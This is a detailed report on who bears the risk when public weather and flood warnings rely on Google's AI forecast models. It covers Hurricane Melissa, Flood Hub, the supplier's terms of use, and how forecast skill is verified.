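# Who bears the risk when public warnings depend on a commercial AI forecast model

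## How a forecast becomes a public warning, and where a commercial model enters

A public weather warning is an official notice that dangerous weather is likely in a given place, issued early enough for people to act. By law, a national weather service or a civil protection agency (the warning authority) usually issues it. For decades, public bodies also built and ran the computer models behind these warnings. In the past few years, companies have started building forecast models with machine learning, and some of these now match or beat the public ones. In this report, a commercial model is one that a company (the supplier) builds and controls, whether or not it charges for the output.

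The best-documented cases involve Google. The US National Hurricane Center uses weather and cyclone forecasts from Google's WeatherNext models, and Google's Flood Hub website shows flood forecasts for about 150 countries. If one of these forecasts is wrong, the error may come from a model that the warning authority neither built nor controls. Who is responsible for the harm depends partly on contracts and statutes, but first on where the model is used in the process that leads from forecast to warning, and on whether anyone between its output and the public had the time and means to notice the error.

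### From aircraft to siren

Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025, is a useful example of how a forecast becomes a public warning because the forecasters recorded their reasoning at the time. The storm killed 45 people in Jamaica and 95 across the region, and caused $8.8 billion in damage in Jamaica alone, according to the official figures in The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026).

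The chain starts with observations. Three days before Melissa made landfall, Air Force Reserve aircraft were measuring winds inside the storm, while a radar in Kingston and several satellites tracked its structure. Public bodies run these instruments. A weather centre then combines the measurements with its own previous short-range forecast to produce an analysis, the best estimate of the atmosphere's current state. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, has asked whether Melissa was too small for its system to handle properly, even though aircraft had sampled the storm well. An error in the analysis passes into every model that starts from it.

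The model turns the analysis into a forecast for the coming days. In the hurricane case, this is the only step Google supplies. A forecaster at the National Hurricane Center compares the output of several models with the latest observations and writes the official forecast. The center then decides whether to issue alerts for US coasts. It says it usually issues a watch, the lower level of alert, 48 hours before dangerous conditions begin, and a warning 36 hours before. The center also sends its forecasts to nearly 30 countries, but the Meteorological Service in Kingston was responsible for deciding whether to warn Jamaicans.

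Delivering the warning is a separate step, and different organizations control different channels. The Hurricane Center publishes on its website, posts automatically on X with each public advisory and broadcasts live when a storm threatens land. Civil protection agencies and mobile network operators usually control the sirens and the emergency messages that reach every phone in an area. Finally, residents decide whether to leave, which depends on having somewhere to go and the money to get there.

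### What an AI model does differently

A physics-based model starts from the analysis and solves the equations of the atmosphere forward in time, which requires a supercomputer for each forecast. An AI model also starts from an analysis, but it applies statistical relationships between variables such as pressure, wind and temperature that its developers have extracted from past weather. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* draws this distinction. Hogsett adds that the two kinds of model make different errors, which is useful to a forecaster who has both.

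AI models are also fast. WeatherNext produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's own chips, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). But nobody can fully explain why a model produced a particular forecast. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who has advised the Hurricane Center, calls such models a "black box" in an interview in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). WeatherNext predicts hurricane strength successfully from data on a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres, which specialists had thought far too coarse, and even Google DeepMind describes this success as an open research question.

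Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather made by running old observations through one modern system. A centre's original analyses of a storm in 1985 and one in 2015 came from very different software, so part of any difference between them would come from the software. For WeatherNext, Google DeepMind combined nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data with records of nearly 5,000 historical storms.

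Fine-tuning is a final stage of training that adapts the model to the recent data it will use in operation. For example, if live analyses were half a degree warmer over tropical seas than the reanalysis, a model trained only on the reanalysis would start every forecast from a slightly warmer ocean than the one it was trained on, and might exaggerate storms. Fine-tuning on recent live analyses can correct for that.

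An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts for the same period. The spread among them indicates how uncertain the outcome is. In 2025 Google's hurricane model produced 50 forecasts at a time. If 40 of the 50 show a storm reaching Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale, the natural reading is that the storm has an 80% chance of reaching it.

Whether that reading is right depends on calibration, which means that events given an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time. The Hurricane Center's "cone", for example, maps where a storm's centre may go. The Center draws circles around the forecast positions, sized so that two-thirds of its forecast errors over the previous five years would have fallen inside. For a five-day Atlantic forecast in 2026, the radius is 200 nautical miles, about 370 kilometres. The cone is well calibrated if storm centres stay inside it about two times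 in three, and too narrow if they stay inside only half the time. Melissa did reach Category 5, but one storm cannot show whether the forecast probability was right, because that outcome would be compatible with a true chance of 50% or 95%.

### The Hurricane Center and Melissa

The Hurricane Center began using Google's model for research. NOAA, the US agency that includes the Center, entered a cooperative research and development agreement with Google. Under the agreement, Google supplies cyclone forecasts in near real time and hosts Weather Lab, the website that displays them. NOAA evaluates new and updated versions of the model and gives feedback. The Center remains responsible for watches and warnings.

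The model was experimental during the 2025 season. Hogsett says that the Center and its partners tested AI tools before using any of them for operational decisions, and that forecasters began to work them into real forecasts as they gained experience during the season. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) calls 2025 the first season with AI models in real-time operations, but notes that many of these systems were still under development and that some did not reach forecasters reliably on time. The model's experimental status did not keep its output out of warnings, and forecasters were already relying on it when Melissa formed.

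A week before landfall, the models disagreed on where the storm would go (Michigan Public, 2025). Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) reports that Google's model settled early, with 80% confidence five days ahead in a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica. The official forecast at the same lead time was nearly as severe. The National Hurricane Center predicted a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica when the system was still a tropical storm with winds of only 40 knots (Reinhart, *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*).

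The best evidence of what the model contributed is *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), which Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty at the National Hurricane Center, wrote on the morning of 25 October, before anyone knew the outcome. He set aside the main American global model, which had been an outlier to the east since the storm formed. He moved the predicted track slightly south for the first two days and gave weight to the Google and ECMWF AI models, the best track guidance of the season so far. He was more cautious about intensity. Roughly 40 of Google's 50 ensemble members had Melissa becoming a Category 5 storm, but Papin kept the landfall forecast at the upper end of Category 4, writing that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was still uncertain.

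The Center moved to Category 5 soon afterwards, almost three days before landfall, when Melissa was still a Category 1 hurricane. It had never before forecast a Category 5 from so weak a start. (Papin's count also fits a little awkwardly with Google DeepMind's statement that the model was near 100% certain three days ahead. The company may be using a slightly later run.)

The note leaves little doubt that Google's model influenced the forecast, and Papin's intensity forecast was closer to Google's ensemble average than to any other guidance. But nobody can test what forecasters would have predicted in October 2025 without it. Cangialosi and colleagues credit improved physics-based regional models as well as AI ensembles for forecasters' willingness to predict such extreme strengthening. Hogsett warns against judging a tool by one storm and says the traditional models did better in other cases.

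By May 2026 Google DeepMind was describing its model as an integral part of the Center's guidance for track and intensity. For the 2026 season the company increased the ensemble from 50 members to 1,000 to capture rare outcomes such as sudden strengthening.

### Flood Hub

Flood Hub covers much more of the chain. One model estimates how much water will flow in a river, and a second uses that estimate to map which areas will flood and how deeply (Google, *What are the Different Models?*). River forecasts reach up to seven days ahead. In March 2026 Google added forecasts of flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead (Wittenberg 2026, *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding*). The flash flood model gives a probability for each 20-by-20-kilometre square, and only for densely populated areas. It cannot predict floods caused by dam or levee failures. Google's *How does the Urban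 Flash Flood Model Work?* lists inputs that include ECMWF forecasts, satellite and NOAA rainfall data, and the output of Google DeepMind's weather model. The flash flood model therefore uses the output of another commercial model, and both depend on public data.

The service is free, and Google intends it for governments, local aid organisations and people at risk. Google Research's *Flood Forecasting* says the service covers more than 150 countries and two billion people. The list in Google's *Which locations are covered by the forecasts?* has 154 entries, but five are overseas territories such as Puerto Rico and New Caledonia, so "about 150 countries" is the safer figure. The quality of the data behind the forecasts varies from place to place. In an older description, Google Research separated just over 100 countries with verified data from others where it relied on "virtual gauges", points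 where the model estimates river flow because measurements are scarce.

### Five forms of reliance

These cases differ in who decides to act on the forecast, and in who could stop a bad one.

| Form of reliance | Who decides to act | Who could catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| One source among several for a human forecaster | Warning authority | The forecaster, by comparing models and observations |
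| Main or only source | Warning authority | The forecaster, mostly from local observations |
| Company alerts straight to the public | Supplier | The supplier beforehand, the recipient afterwards |
| Automatic trigger for aid | Whoever fixed the trigger in advance | Nobody on the day, unless the rules allow a stop |
| Open weights that the agency runs itself | Warning authority | Agency staff, who can also test and rerun the model |

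Papin's note shows how the check works when a model is one source among several. Forecasters can use disagreement between models to see where to look, and the aircraft data give them an independent standard. Models also disagreed about Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026. Google's model had the track right from the outset, while conventional models first pointed to Louisiana. Meszaros reports that Google's model did worse on intensity than the Center's blended forecast. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that the model was outperforming even the Center's official track forecasts in 2026. If that continues, the check could weaken, because forecasters will have less reason to overrule the model, even when it is wrong.

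When the commercial model is the main or only source, that disagreement disappears. In a disclaimer quoted by the NZ Herald, Google tells users not to treat Flood Hub as their sole source in an emergency. That advice is hardest to follow on rivers without physical gauges, where Flood Hub adds most. Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, present forecasts for these rivers as a main achievement, but a weather service with no gauges and few hydrologists may have little to compare them with. It could consult GloFAS, a public European flood model with global coverage, though Google Research rates its own forecasts as more accurate. Otherwise it has to rely on someone looking at the river, and by the time they can confirm the forecast, much of the seven days' notice has gone.

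Alerts sent directly from the company to the public bypass the official forecaster. Google shows flood forecasts in Search and Maps and sends notifications to phones in the affected area that have location services switched on. Google's *SOS Alerts FAQs* says that in some countries government agencies supply the water levels at which a river becomes dangerous, and Google coordinates its alerts with theirs. Elsewhere the global model uses estimated levels, usually derived from past floods, and the help page mentions no such coordination. Google sends notifications from the global model only when a forecast meets a higher confidence threshold, which should reduce false alarms but presumably also means more missed floods. Google sets that threshold, and recipients have no way to examine it. The notice on Google Research's *Flood Hub* tells users to check official sources.

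Google also passes on warnings written by official agencies, through partnerships in over 100 countries. The agencies, not Google, decide whether to issue these warnings. A resident who sees both kinds of message in the same app may not notice the difference.

With an automatic trigger, an aid organisation sets a forecast threshold in advance and releases money when the forecast crosses it. People use their judgment months earlier, when they choose the threshold. Flood Hub makes this technically easy because governments and organisations can request a data feed directly into their own systems, as Google Research's *Flood forecasting resources* explains. In practice, the decision can be less automatic. In Nigeria's Kogi State in 2024, the charity GiveDirectly decided when to pay by combining Flood Hub data with residents' knowledge of flood patterns and their monitoring of water levels, so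 residents could have caught an error that an automatic trigger would have missed. GiveDirectly sent money to 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October, before the flood peaked on 21 October, according to Ya Libnan's *When AI gives families time to escape a flood* (2026).

Finally, open weights are trained model files that an agency can download and run. In August 2026 Google DeepMind released the weights and code of WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones, and listed operational forecasting among the permitted uses. An agency that runs its own copy can decide when to change versions and replay past storms to see where the model fails, neither of which is possible with a feed from the supplier. It must also run the system itself, and it inherits any weaknesses left by the training, in a model that its makers cannot fully explain. Flood Hub is not yet as open. Google Research has published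 the framework for its river model, which lets others train a similar model on similar data but does not give them a copy of the one behind the daily forecasts.

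## What the supplier's terms of use promise and exclude

A weather service that uses WeatherNext forecasts enters a contract with Google, because using the data is enough to accept Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025). The terms cover the downloadable forecasts and the Weather Lab website, and they leave almost all of the risk of a bad forecast with the user.

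The clauses below come from the version of 3 June 2025, and Google has changed at least one rule since then. The terms apply to "real-time" data, which in 2025 meant forecasts and any data about the past 48 hours. By September 2026, Google's disclaimer page had shortened that period to one hour. Older data falls under CC BY 4.0, an open licence that lets anyone reuse material if they credit its source. The change hardly matters for warnings, because a forecast for tomorrow stays under the stricter terms until tomorrow has passed. An agency should still check the current terms before relying on any clause. Changes generally take effect 14 days after Google posts them, but those that concern functionality or are made for legal reasons take effect immediately.

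### What a user may do with the data

Anyone with a Google account can apply for the WeatherNext forecasts, and Google usually approves requests within five to seven business days. The terms allow use for "any internal purpose", so a forecaster may consult WeatherNext alongside other models.

A user may publish a "Value Added Service", meaning a product made from the data for a purpose that the data alone could not serve, provided that nobody can easily reconstruct the data from it. A written flood warning seems to qualify, but a rainfall map probably does not. Google treats data that a user has only recoloured, cropped or reformatted as unmodified, and unmodified data may go only to a few kinds of recipient, such as contractors. A weather service that posts such a map on its website during a storm probably breaches the contract.

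Published products must also carry a credit line, which describes the data as "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use". The same wording was still in the credit line for historical data in Google's September 2026 listing for WeatherNext 3. Read literally, it would require an evacuation warning based on WeatherNext to include a notice that its source is unfit for the purpose. The terms do not forbid operational use, but in practice this wording leaves validation to the user. The user cannot rely on Google's published test results instead, because Google states in the listing that the operational model may not be as accurate as the research model in the paper.

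Some warning authorities cannot accept the terms because Google bars residents of Japan, South Korea and Indonesia, and of sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. Google gives no reason for excluding the first three. Users elsewhere must not make the data available in any of these countries.

### What Google excludes

Google supplies the data "as is" and promises nothing about their accuracy or fitness for any purpose. The user alone decides whether the data are suitable and assumes all the risks of using them. The wording is close to that of Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. Lawyers wrote that licence for programs that might crash, but when the product is a hurricane forecast, similar terms leave the user with the risk that the forecast is wrong.

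The indemnity also requires an organisation to cover Google's damages and legal fees if a third party sues over the organisation's unlawful use of the data, its Value Added Service or its breach of the terms. It is unclear whether "unlawful" also applies to the Value Added Service. If it does not, the clause covers any lawsuit about a published warning, even if the warning was lawful. The organisation does not pay to the extent that Google's own breach, negligence or wilful misconduct caused the liability. Bodies that are legally exempt from indemnifying others owe nothing, which protects many governments. US federal agencies, for example, generally cannot agree to open-ended indemnities, because the Antideficiency Act bars them from committing money that Congress has not appropriated. A charity or a private forecasting company usually has no such protection.

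Google then excludes all liability to the user for any loss, on any legal ground. In the next sentence, it limits its total liability for all claims, including claims for its own negligence, to USD 500. The cap would be unnecessary if the full exclusion held, so it is presumably a fallback in case a court rejects the exclusion. Google also acknowledges in the terms that a contract cannot limit certain legal rights. Liability law determines whether courts would uphold either limit. California law governs the contract, and disputes go to the courts of Santa Clara County unless the user's local law prevents it.

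Google may also change or discontinue the data at its sole discretion, and promises only to "endeavour" to give reasonable notice. It used this right on 29 July 2026, when it withdrew the forecasts of two older models and told users to move to WeatherNext 2, according to its *Model deprecation* page. On the same page, Google warned that WeatherNext 2 might have lost some accuracy after ECMWF updated its system in May, and gave no date for a fix. If Google starts charging for the data, it must give a month's written notice, but the clause does not commit it to accept more liability in return.

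Google can suspend or end a user's access at any time on serious grounds, such as a breach of the terms. If Google ends access rather than suspending it, the user must delete the data and every product made from them, and tell all recipients to stop using those products. A warning authority whose access ended during a storm would therefore have to ask the public to disregard its own warnings. The clause contains no exception for emergencies, though Google would be unlikely to enforce it in one.

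### Late forecasts and who to call

Google publishes delivery times for its WeatherNext 3 forecasts but describes them as targets. The forecast that starts from conditions at midnight UTC is due at 07:45 in one of Google's data services and at 08:10 in two others. Deliveries typically vary by 15 minutes either way, and occasionally by an hour or more. The model also runs every hour in between, producing shorter forecasts that reach 48 hours ahead. These arrive a little over seven hours after their start time, so about 41 hours of forecast remain. That is enough for a river that rises over two days, but the forecast is of limited use for a thunderstorm that forms and floods a city within an afternoon.

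If a forecast is more than an hour late, Google asks the user to send an email with a prescribed subject line. It asks for a similar email about strange-looking model output, with a short code sample that reproduces the problem. Organisations that run the model on Google's cloud and pay for a support contract can open a support case instead. The only response time Google gives is five to seven days for approving new users. The terms provide no compensation for a late or missing forecast.

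### The agreement with NOAA

The National Hurricane Center may have better terms. NOAA's research agreement with Google is a separate contract, and Google's standard terms allow for other conditions that the company has expressly agreed to in writing. NOAA's announcement says the data is supplied for evaluation, improvement and "integration within NOAA's technical infrastructure". In the same announcement, Ferran Alet, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, says he looks forward to the smooth integration of AI models into the Center's operations. So both sides intended real-world use from the start, contrary to the standard credit line.

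The announcement does not mention liability, indemnity, delivery times, notice before a version change or what happens if Google stops the supply. The agreement could differ most from the standard terms on these points, and outsiders cannot tell who would bear the cost of a failure without seeing its text.

Google's standard terms replace any other agreement on the same subject from the date a user accepts them, and Google applies them to live forecasts on Weather Lab. If a forecaster opened that website after NOAA signed its agreement, Google could argue that the standard terms now govern. The argument looks weak, because anyone who accepts the terms for an organisation must have the authority to bind it, and a forecaster on shift is unlikely to have it. Elsewhere, in its general terms for data feeds, Google does include special provisions for US federal agencies.

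### Public claims and private disclaimers

The separate disclaimer page is clearer than the contract. It describes WeatherNext as an experimental system and tells users to "never rely on WeatherNext as a sole source of information" where life and property are at stake, and to always defer to official alerts. This is good advice for a resident, but it does not help a warning authority, which issues those alerts itself.

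Google describes the same product differently when promoting it to users. Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather* calls WeatherNext 3 the company's "flagship operational model". Google's *Benefits and limitations* recommends it to people whose work relies on ECMWF or NOAA models as "a compelling alternative". Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* advertises better decisions and highlights how WeatherNext helped the Hurricane Center with Hurricane Melissa, but further down the page it describes Weather Lab as an experimental research platform.

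The claims about saving lives mostly concern floods. Google says in *Flood Response* that early warnings can save lives, and Google Research presents its flash flood training data as a step towards "life-saving forecasts". Google also said that in 2021 it sent 115 million flood notifications to 23 million people, "helping save countless lives". The NZ Herald article that quoted this claim also included Google's advice not to use Flood Hub alone in an emergency.

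A warning authority could fairly complain that Google wants the credit without the responsibility. When the Melissa forecast went well, the company publicised its role. If the model had predicted that the storm would hit the wrong island, the same use would have counted as unapproved under the standard terms, and the forecaster would have borne the risk. The complaint is strongest where Google invites agencies to switch from public models, since those agencies are doing what the company asked.

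Google's defence is that it could not offer a free research service without excluding liability. A storm like Melissa causes billions of dollars in damage, and no company would give away forecasts if one error could expose it to claims on that scale. If Google were liable, it would probably withdraw the data, and countries with few gauges and forecasters would lose the most. Public suppliers also disclaim liability. ECMWF accepts none for errors in its open data, according to the notice that Google reproduces in the listing of an older WeatherNext dataset.

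The defence is convincing about why Google limits what it will pay for errors, but it does not explain why Google calls a model operational on one page and unfit for real-world use on another. A company can limit its liability and still describe accurately what it has tested the product for. An agency currently has to guess whether the credit line reflects a real gap in testing or is left over from an earlier research project.

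### Flood Hub and the flood data feed

The notice on Flood Hub directs users to official sources and otherwise states only that flood conditions are approximate and for information. It is less clear which contract applies to Flood Hub. Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms* includes Search and Maps, which both carry Google's flood alerts, but not Flood Hub. Google says it tries to keep the list up to date, so the omission may be an oversight.

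Google's (2026) general terms, which took effect on 30 July, apply at least to Search and Maps. They too exclude any promise of accuracy. They limit Google's liability to the greater of USD 200 or the past year's fees, which means USD 200 for a free service. Unlike the WeatherNext terms, they expressly set no limit on liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Their indemnity covers only unlawful use and breaches of the terms, but it has no exception for cases where Google was also at fault. They also name the United Nations as a body that keeps its legal immunities. This matters because the UN World Food Programme built Flood Hub forecasts into its own alert system while Google was introducing the service in Myanmar.

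Access to the flood data feed (an API) is mainly for non-commercial use, while the forecasts are licensed under CC BY 4.0. Google's (2021) general API terms presumably also apply, except where they conflict with specific terms for the flood feed. According to Google's *REST Resource*, each gauge has a field that shows whether Google has verified the quality of the gauge's model. This field is more useful to a warning authority than a disclaimer, because the authority could set its system to ignore unverified gauges or to require a second source before acting on them.

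A national weather service can also get the forecasts through an intermediary. Google Research names two, the Dutch research institute Deltares and the Japanese company WNI, which offer the model's output to their own clients. The service can then negotiate its contract with the intermediary, although the intermediary still depends on Google for the forecasts.

### Open weights and other suppliers

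Open weights come with simpler legal terms but are more work for the agency to use. Google licenses the code under Apache 2.0 and the model files under CC BY 4.0. Both licences exclude warranties and, as far as the law allows, all liability, so the agency cannot claim even USD 500. But the agency owes no indemnity for its ordinary use of the model, and Google cannot withdraw the model from a user who follows the licence.

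An agency should check which model it is getting. The disclaimer page lists WeatherNext 2 among the open models, but not WeatherNext 3, the newest. But Google's *Release notes* for August 2026 name a "WeatherNext 2-mini", whose test results may differ from those of the full model. For floods, the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute has connected Google's open-source river framework to its forecasting software. Google Research reports that the forecasts were about as good as those of traditional models calibrated to local rivers.

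Google also lets customers run WeatherNext on its cloud, under the Google Cloud terms. These customers may not use the forecasts to develop a similar or competing product, which could stop a weather service from training its own model on them. Public bodies in the UK can buy Google's cloud services through a government marketplace, where Google Cloud (2026) has filed its standard agreement. A paying agency could still bear most of a loss. If it paid USD 100,000 a year and its contract used the formula in Google's general terms, Google's liability would be capped at USD 100,000, or 1% of a USD 10 million loss.

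Other suppliers protect themselves in similar ways. The Weather Company can suspend access at any time without notice during the 30-day trial covered by its *Weather Data Service Trial Evaluation Terms*. Although ECMWF is a public body, it also warns in its online data store terms that data may sometimes be unavailable because of scheduled maintenance or unforeseen circumstances.

### A missed flood that costs USD 10 million

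Suppose a river agency relies mainly on WeatherNext under the standard terms. The forecast shows 40 millimetres of rain, and the agency publishes a bulletin giving a low flood risk. Then 160 millimetres fall and the river floods a town. The agency loses USD 1 million to damaged pumping stations and emergency costs, and residents and businesses lose USD 9 million.

| Clause | Agency | Google | Public |
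|---|---|---|---|
| "As is" supply, user assumes the risk | Has no claim that the forecast was wrong | Has broken no promise | Has no contract to rely on |
| Exclusion and cap | Recovers USD 500 at most | Pays USD 500 at most to the agency | Never agreed to the cap |
| Indemnity | May owe Google's costs, unless exempt | Bears what its own fault caused | Can still sue |
| Right to change or discontinue | Must find a replacement | Must try to give notice | May get worse warnings, or none |
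| Suspension or termination | Loses access; after termination, must also withdraw its products | Can cut off access on serious grounds | Loses any products the agency withdraws |
| California law and courts | Usually has to sue in Santa Clara County | Litigates at home | Not bound by the clause |

If the limits hold, the agency bears at least USD 999,500 of its own loss. It would be no better off if the error began in ECMWF's open data, because ECMWF also excludes liability.

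The people who were flooded initially bear the USD 9 million loss. Google's terms give them no rights, but because they are not parties to the contract, they can try to sue the agency or Google under ordinary law. If they sue Google and prove negligence, Google cannot pass on the damages that its negligence caused. The indemnity matters more if Google wins. If Google spends USD 600,000 on lawyers and the court finds it did nothing wrong, it could ask the agency to pay those fees, either because the lawsuit concerned the agency's bulletin or because the agency had posted a recoloured rainfall map in breach of the terms. An agency without a legal exemption could then have lost USD 1.6 million in total, before paying the residents anything.

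## Testing a model before use and watching it in service

Google's terms leave the user to decide whether WeatherNext is good enough for warnings, so a warning authority needs evidence of its own. A good deal is now available from the National Hurricane Center, which has scored Google's model over the 2025 season, and from researchers who have tested AI models on cyclones, heat, cold and African rainfall. The models do well on average, but less consistently in the extreme conditions that warnings are for. An authority also has to keep checking a model after adopting it, and checking it on rare events such as floods can take years.

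### How to score a forecast

Verification means systematically comparing forecasts with what happened. Suppose a river agency issues 12 flood warnings in a year. Floods follow eight of them (hits), and nothing happens after the other four (false alarms). Two more floods arrive without a warning (misses). The two basic measures are then:

- Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses) = 8 / 10 = 80%
- False alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms) = 4 / 12 = 33%

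Neither the hit rate nor the number of false alarms is enough alone. An agency that warned every day would have a hit rate of 100%, and one that waited until water was in the streets would have almost no false alarms. The Hurricane Center also uses the critical success index, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Here, 8 hits out of a total of 14 give an index of 57%.

These measures need a yes-or-no warning. For an ensemble, researchers mostly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rates the whole spread of forecast outcomes:

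CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability of z millimetres of rain or less, and y is the amount that fell. The term 1(z ≥ y) is 0 when z is below y and 1 otherwise. A lower score is better, and for a forecast that gives a single amount, the score is the size of the error.

If 160 millimetres of rain fall in a flood, a single forecast of 40 millimetres scores 120. If half the ensemble members show 40 and half show 160, F is 0.5 across the 120 millimetres in between, and the score is 0.5² × 120 = 30. If only one member in ten shows 160 and the rest show 40, the score is 0.9² × 120, or about 97. But on a day when 40 millimetres fall, the evenly split ensemble still scores 30, while the single forecast scores a perfect 0. An ensemble that always includes a disaster therefore scores worse on ordinary days.

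### Why a good average can hide a missed flood

Suppose model A is wrong by 1 millimetre on 364 ordinary days and by 120 millimetres on the day of the flood. Its average error for the year is 1.3 millimetres. Model B is wrong by 1.5 millimetres on ordinary days and exactly right on the day of the flood, for an average of 1.5 millimetres. A ranking by average error would put model A first.

Global scores have the same problem, since cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in a global simulation. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared Google DeepMind's GenCast with another AI model, FourCastNet 3. GenCast's CRPS was about 1% better averaged over the globe and 3–5% better near cyclones, but in the first days of the forecast it underestimated the strongest winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did. Even a score restricted to the area around the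 storm did not show which model was better on peak wind.

Some scores reward a model for understating the strength of storms. Suppose a storm will bring 40 knots of extra wind to one of two neighbouring grid squares, with equal probability. A model that picks one square is exactly right half the time and otherwise wrong by 40 knots in both squares, so its expected squared error, summed over the two squares, is 1,600. A model that puts 20 knots in each square always has a squared error of 800, half as much, but never predicts the dangerous wind. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a model comparison supported by the World Meteorological Organization, identifies this effect as a cause of excessive smoothing in AI models trained to minimise squared error.

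Testing a model only on disasters favours one that predicts them too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds "marginal" days, when conditions were nearly extreme, to its tests of heat, cold and severe storms. The AI models generally overpredicted on the marginal storm days. A river agency could also test a model on days when the river rose but stayed within its banks.

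Two forecasts with similar errors can also show quite different storms. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored seven forecast systems on 820 extreme events, using 25 measures of how wind, heat and moisture fit together. For the tropical cyclone Meari, two forecasts differed by at most 10% on each of 15 ordinary error measures, but by 9.5 points out of 100 on physical structure. The size of that gap depends partly on tolerances the researchers chose, and they treated a reanalysis as the truth. The benchmark is more useful for showing a forecaster where a model is weak than for deciding which model to buy.

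### Google's model over two hurricane seasons

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the official scores for 2025. The table lists average errors for the Center's official forecast and for the mean of Google's ensemble.

| Basin and lead time | Track forecasts compared | Track error, official / Google (nautical miles) | Wind error, official / Google (knots) |
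|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 170 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 9.3 / 9.4 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 103 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 14.6 / 14.6 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 157 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

Google's model beat the official track forecast in 13 of 16 comparisons across both basins and all eight lead times. It did less well on wind intensity. According to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), an article from the Florida television station Local 10, the model beat the official intensity forecast at most lead times. But the verification tables show it ahead at only three of eight lead times in the Atlantic and none in the eastern Pacific.

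Google DeepMind (2026) says that its three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. For Atlantic tracks in 2025, that is about right compared with ECMWF's physics-based model, which had a two-day error of 65 nautical miles. But DeepMind's three-day forecasts were not as good as the official two-day forecasts, which had an error of 49 nautical miles.

The five-day results rest on few cases. The Center issues a forecast every six hours, so many of the 59 Atlantic forecasts concern the same few storms, and the official forecast's small lead there could easily be due to chance. Google's output was missing for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. The company also updated its storm tracker in September, so the averages may mix two versions. Forecasters could read Google's output before writing their own forecasts, so the results don't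 compare the model with people working without it.

Cangialosi, James Franklin and Mark DeMaria, who all produce or share verification figures for the Center's forecasts, also co-wrote Google's paper in Nature, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can recalculate the figures from archived forecasts, so their involvement is no reason to distrust them. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) did so for wind in *AIFS-TC*, a study from Cambridge and ECMWF, and found an average error of 10.7 knots for both Google's model and the official forecast across the two basins.

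Chalumeau and colleagues, mainly at the French institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, ran another outside check. They compared FGN, a more recent Google DeepMind model, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. FGN gave better track probabilities for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but it underestimated peak winds and its ensemble was imperfectly calibrated. The researchers had dropped 12 of the original 53 storms because too few ensemble members captured them, so the 90% does not cover the storms that were hardest to detect. They also tested no cases without a cyclone, so they could not calculate a false alarm ratio.

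Google's lead in forecasting storm tracks grew in 2026. By 6 September, its five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Franklin's figures in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its wind forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and a blend of models that corrects for their known biases did best on wind.

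These averages don't show how much a model's forecasts change from one run to the next. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii's westernmost islands in September, Google's model had a lower track error than the official forecast and all other guidance, but its early predictions jumped back and forth between runs. The Center moved its track east gradually, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and with steadier timing.

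Forecasts need to be steady because an island cannot start an evacuation in the morning, cancel it at noon and start again in the evening. The Center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. An authority that based its warnings directly on the model's output would get a lower average error, but its forecasts would jump more. Its tests should therefore also measure how much the forecast for a fixed time changes between runs.

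### A good track forecast with a useless wind forecast

ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, beat the Hurricane Center's official track forecasts in 2025 but had essentially no skill in forecasting intensity. Allen and colleagues measured the intensity error across 70 storms worldwide. The average wind error was 28.9 knots and the average bias was −28.8 knots, so almost all of the error came from forecasting storms as too weak. During rapid intensification, when winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day, the error reached 71.1 knots.

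With an error of that size, the model would forecast a hurricane with winds of 120 knots as a tropical storm with winds of about 49 knots. In the forecasts that Allen and colleagues show for Hurricane Melissa and two typhoons, AIFS never predicted hurricane-strength winds. An authority that tested the model only on storm track would have found it excellent. If the authority had then set a trigger at hurricane-force winds, those forecasts would not have met the threshold.

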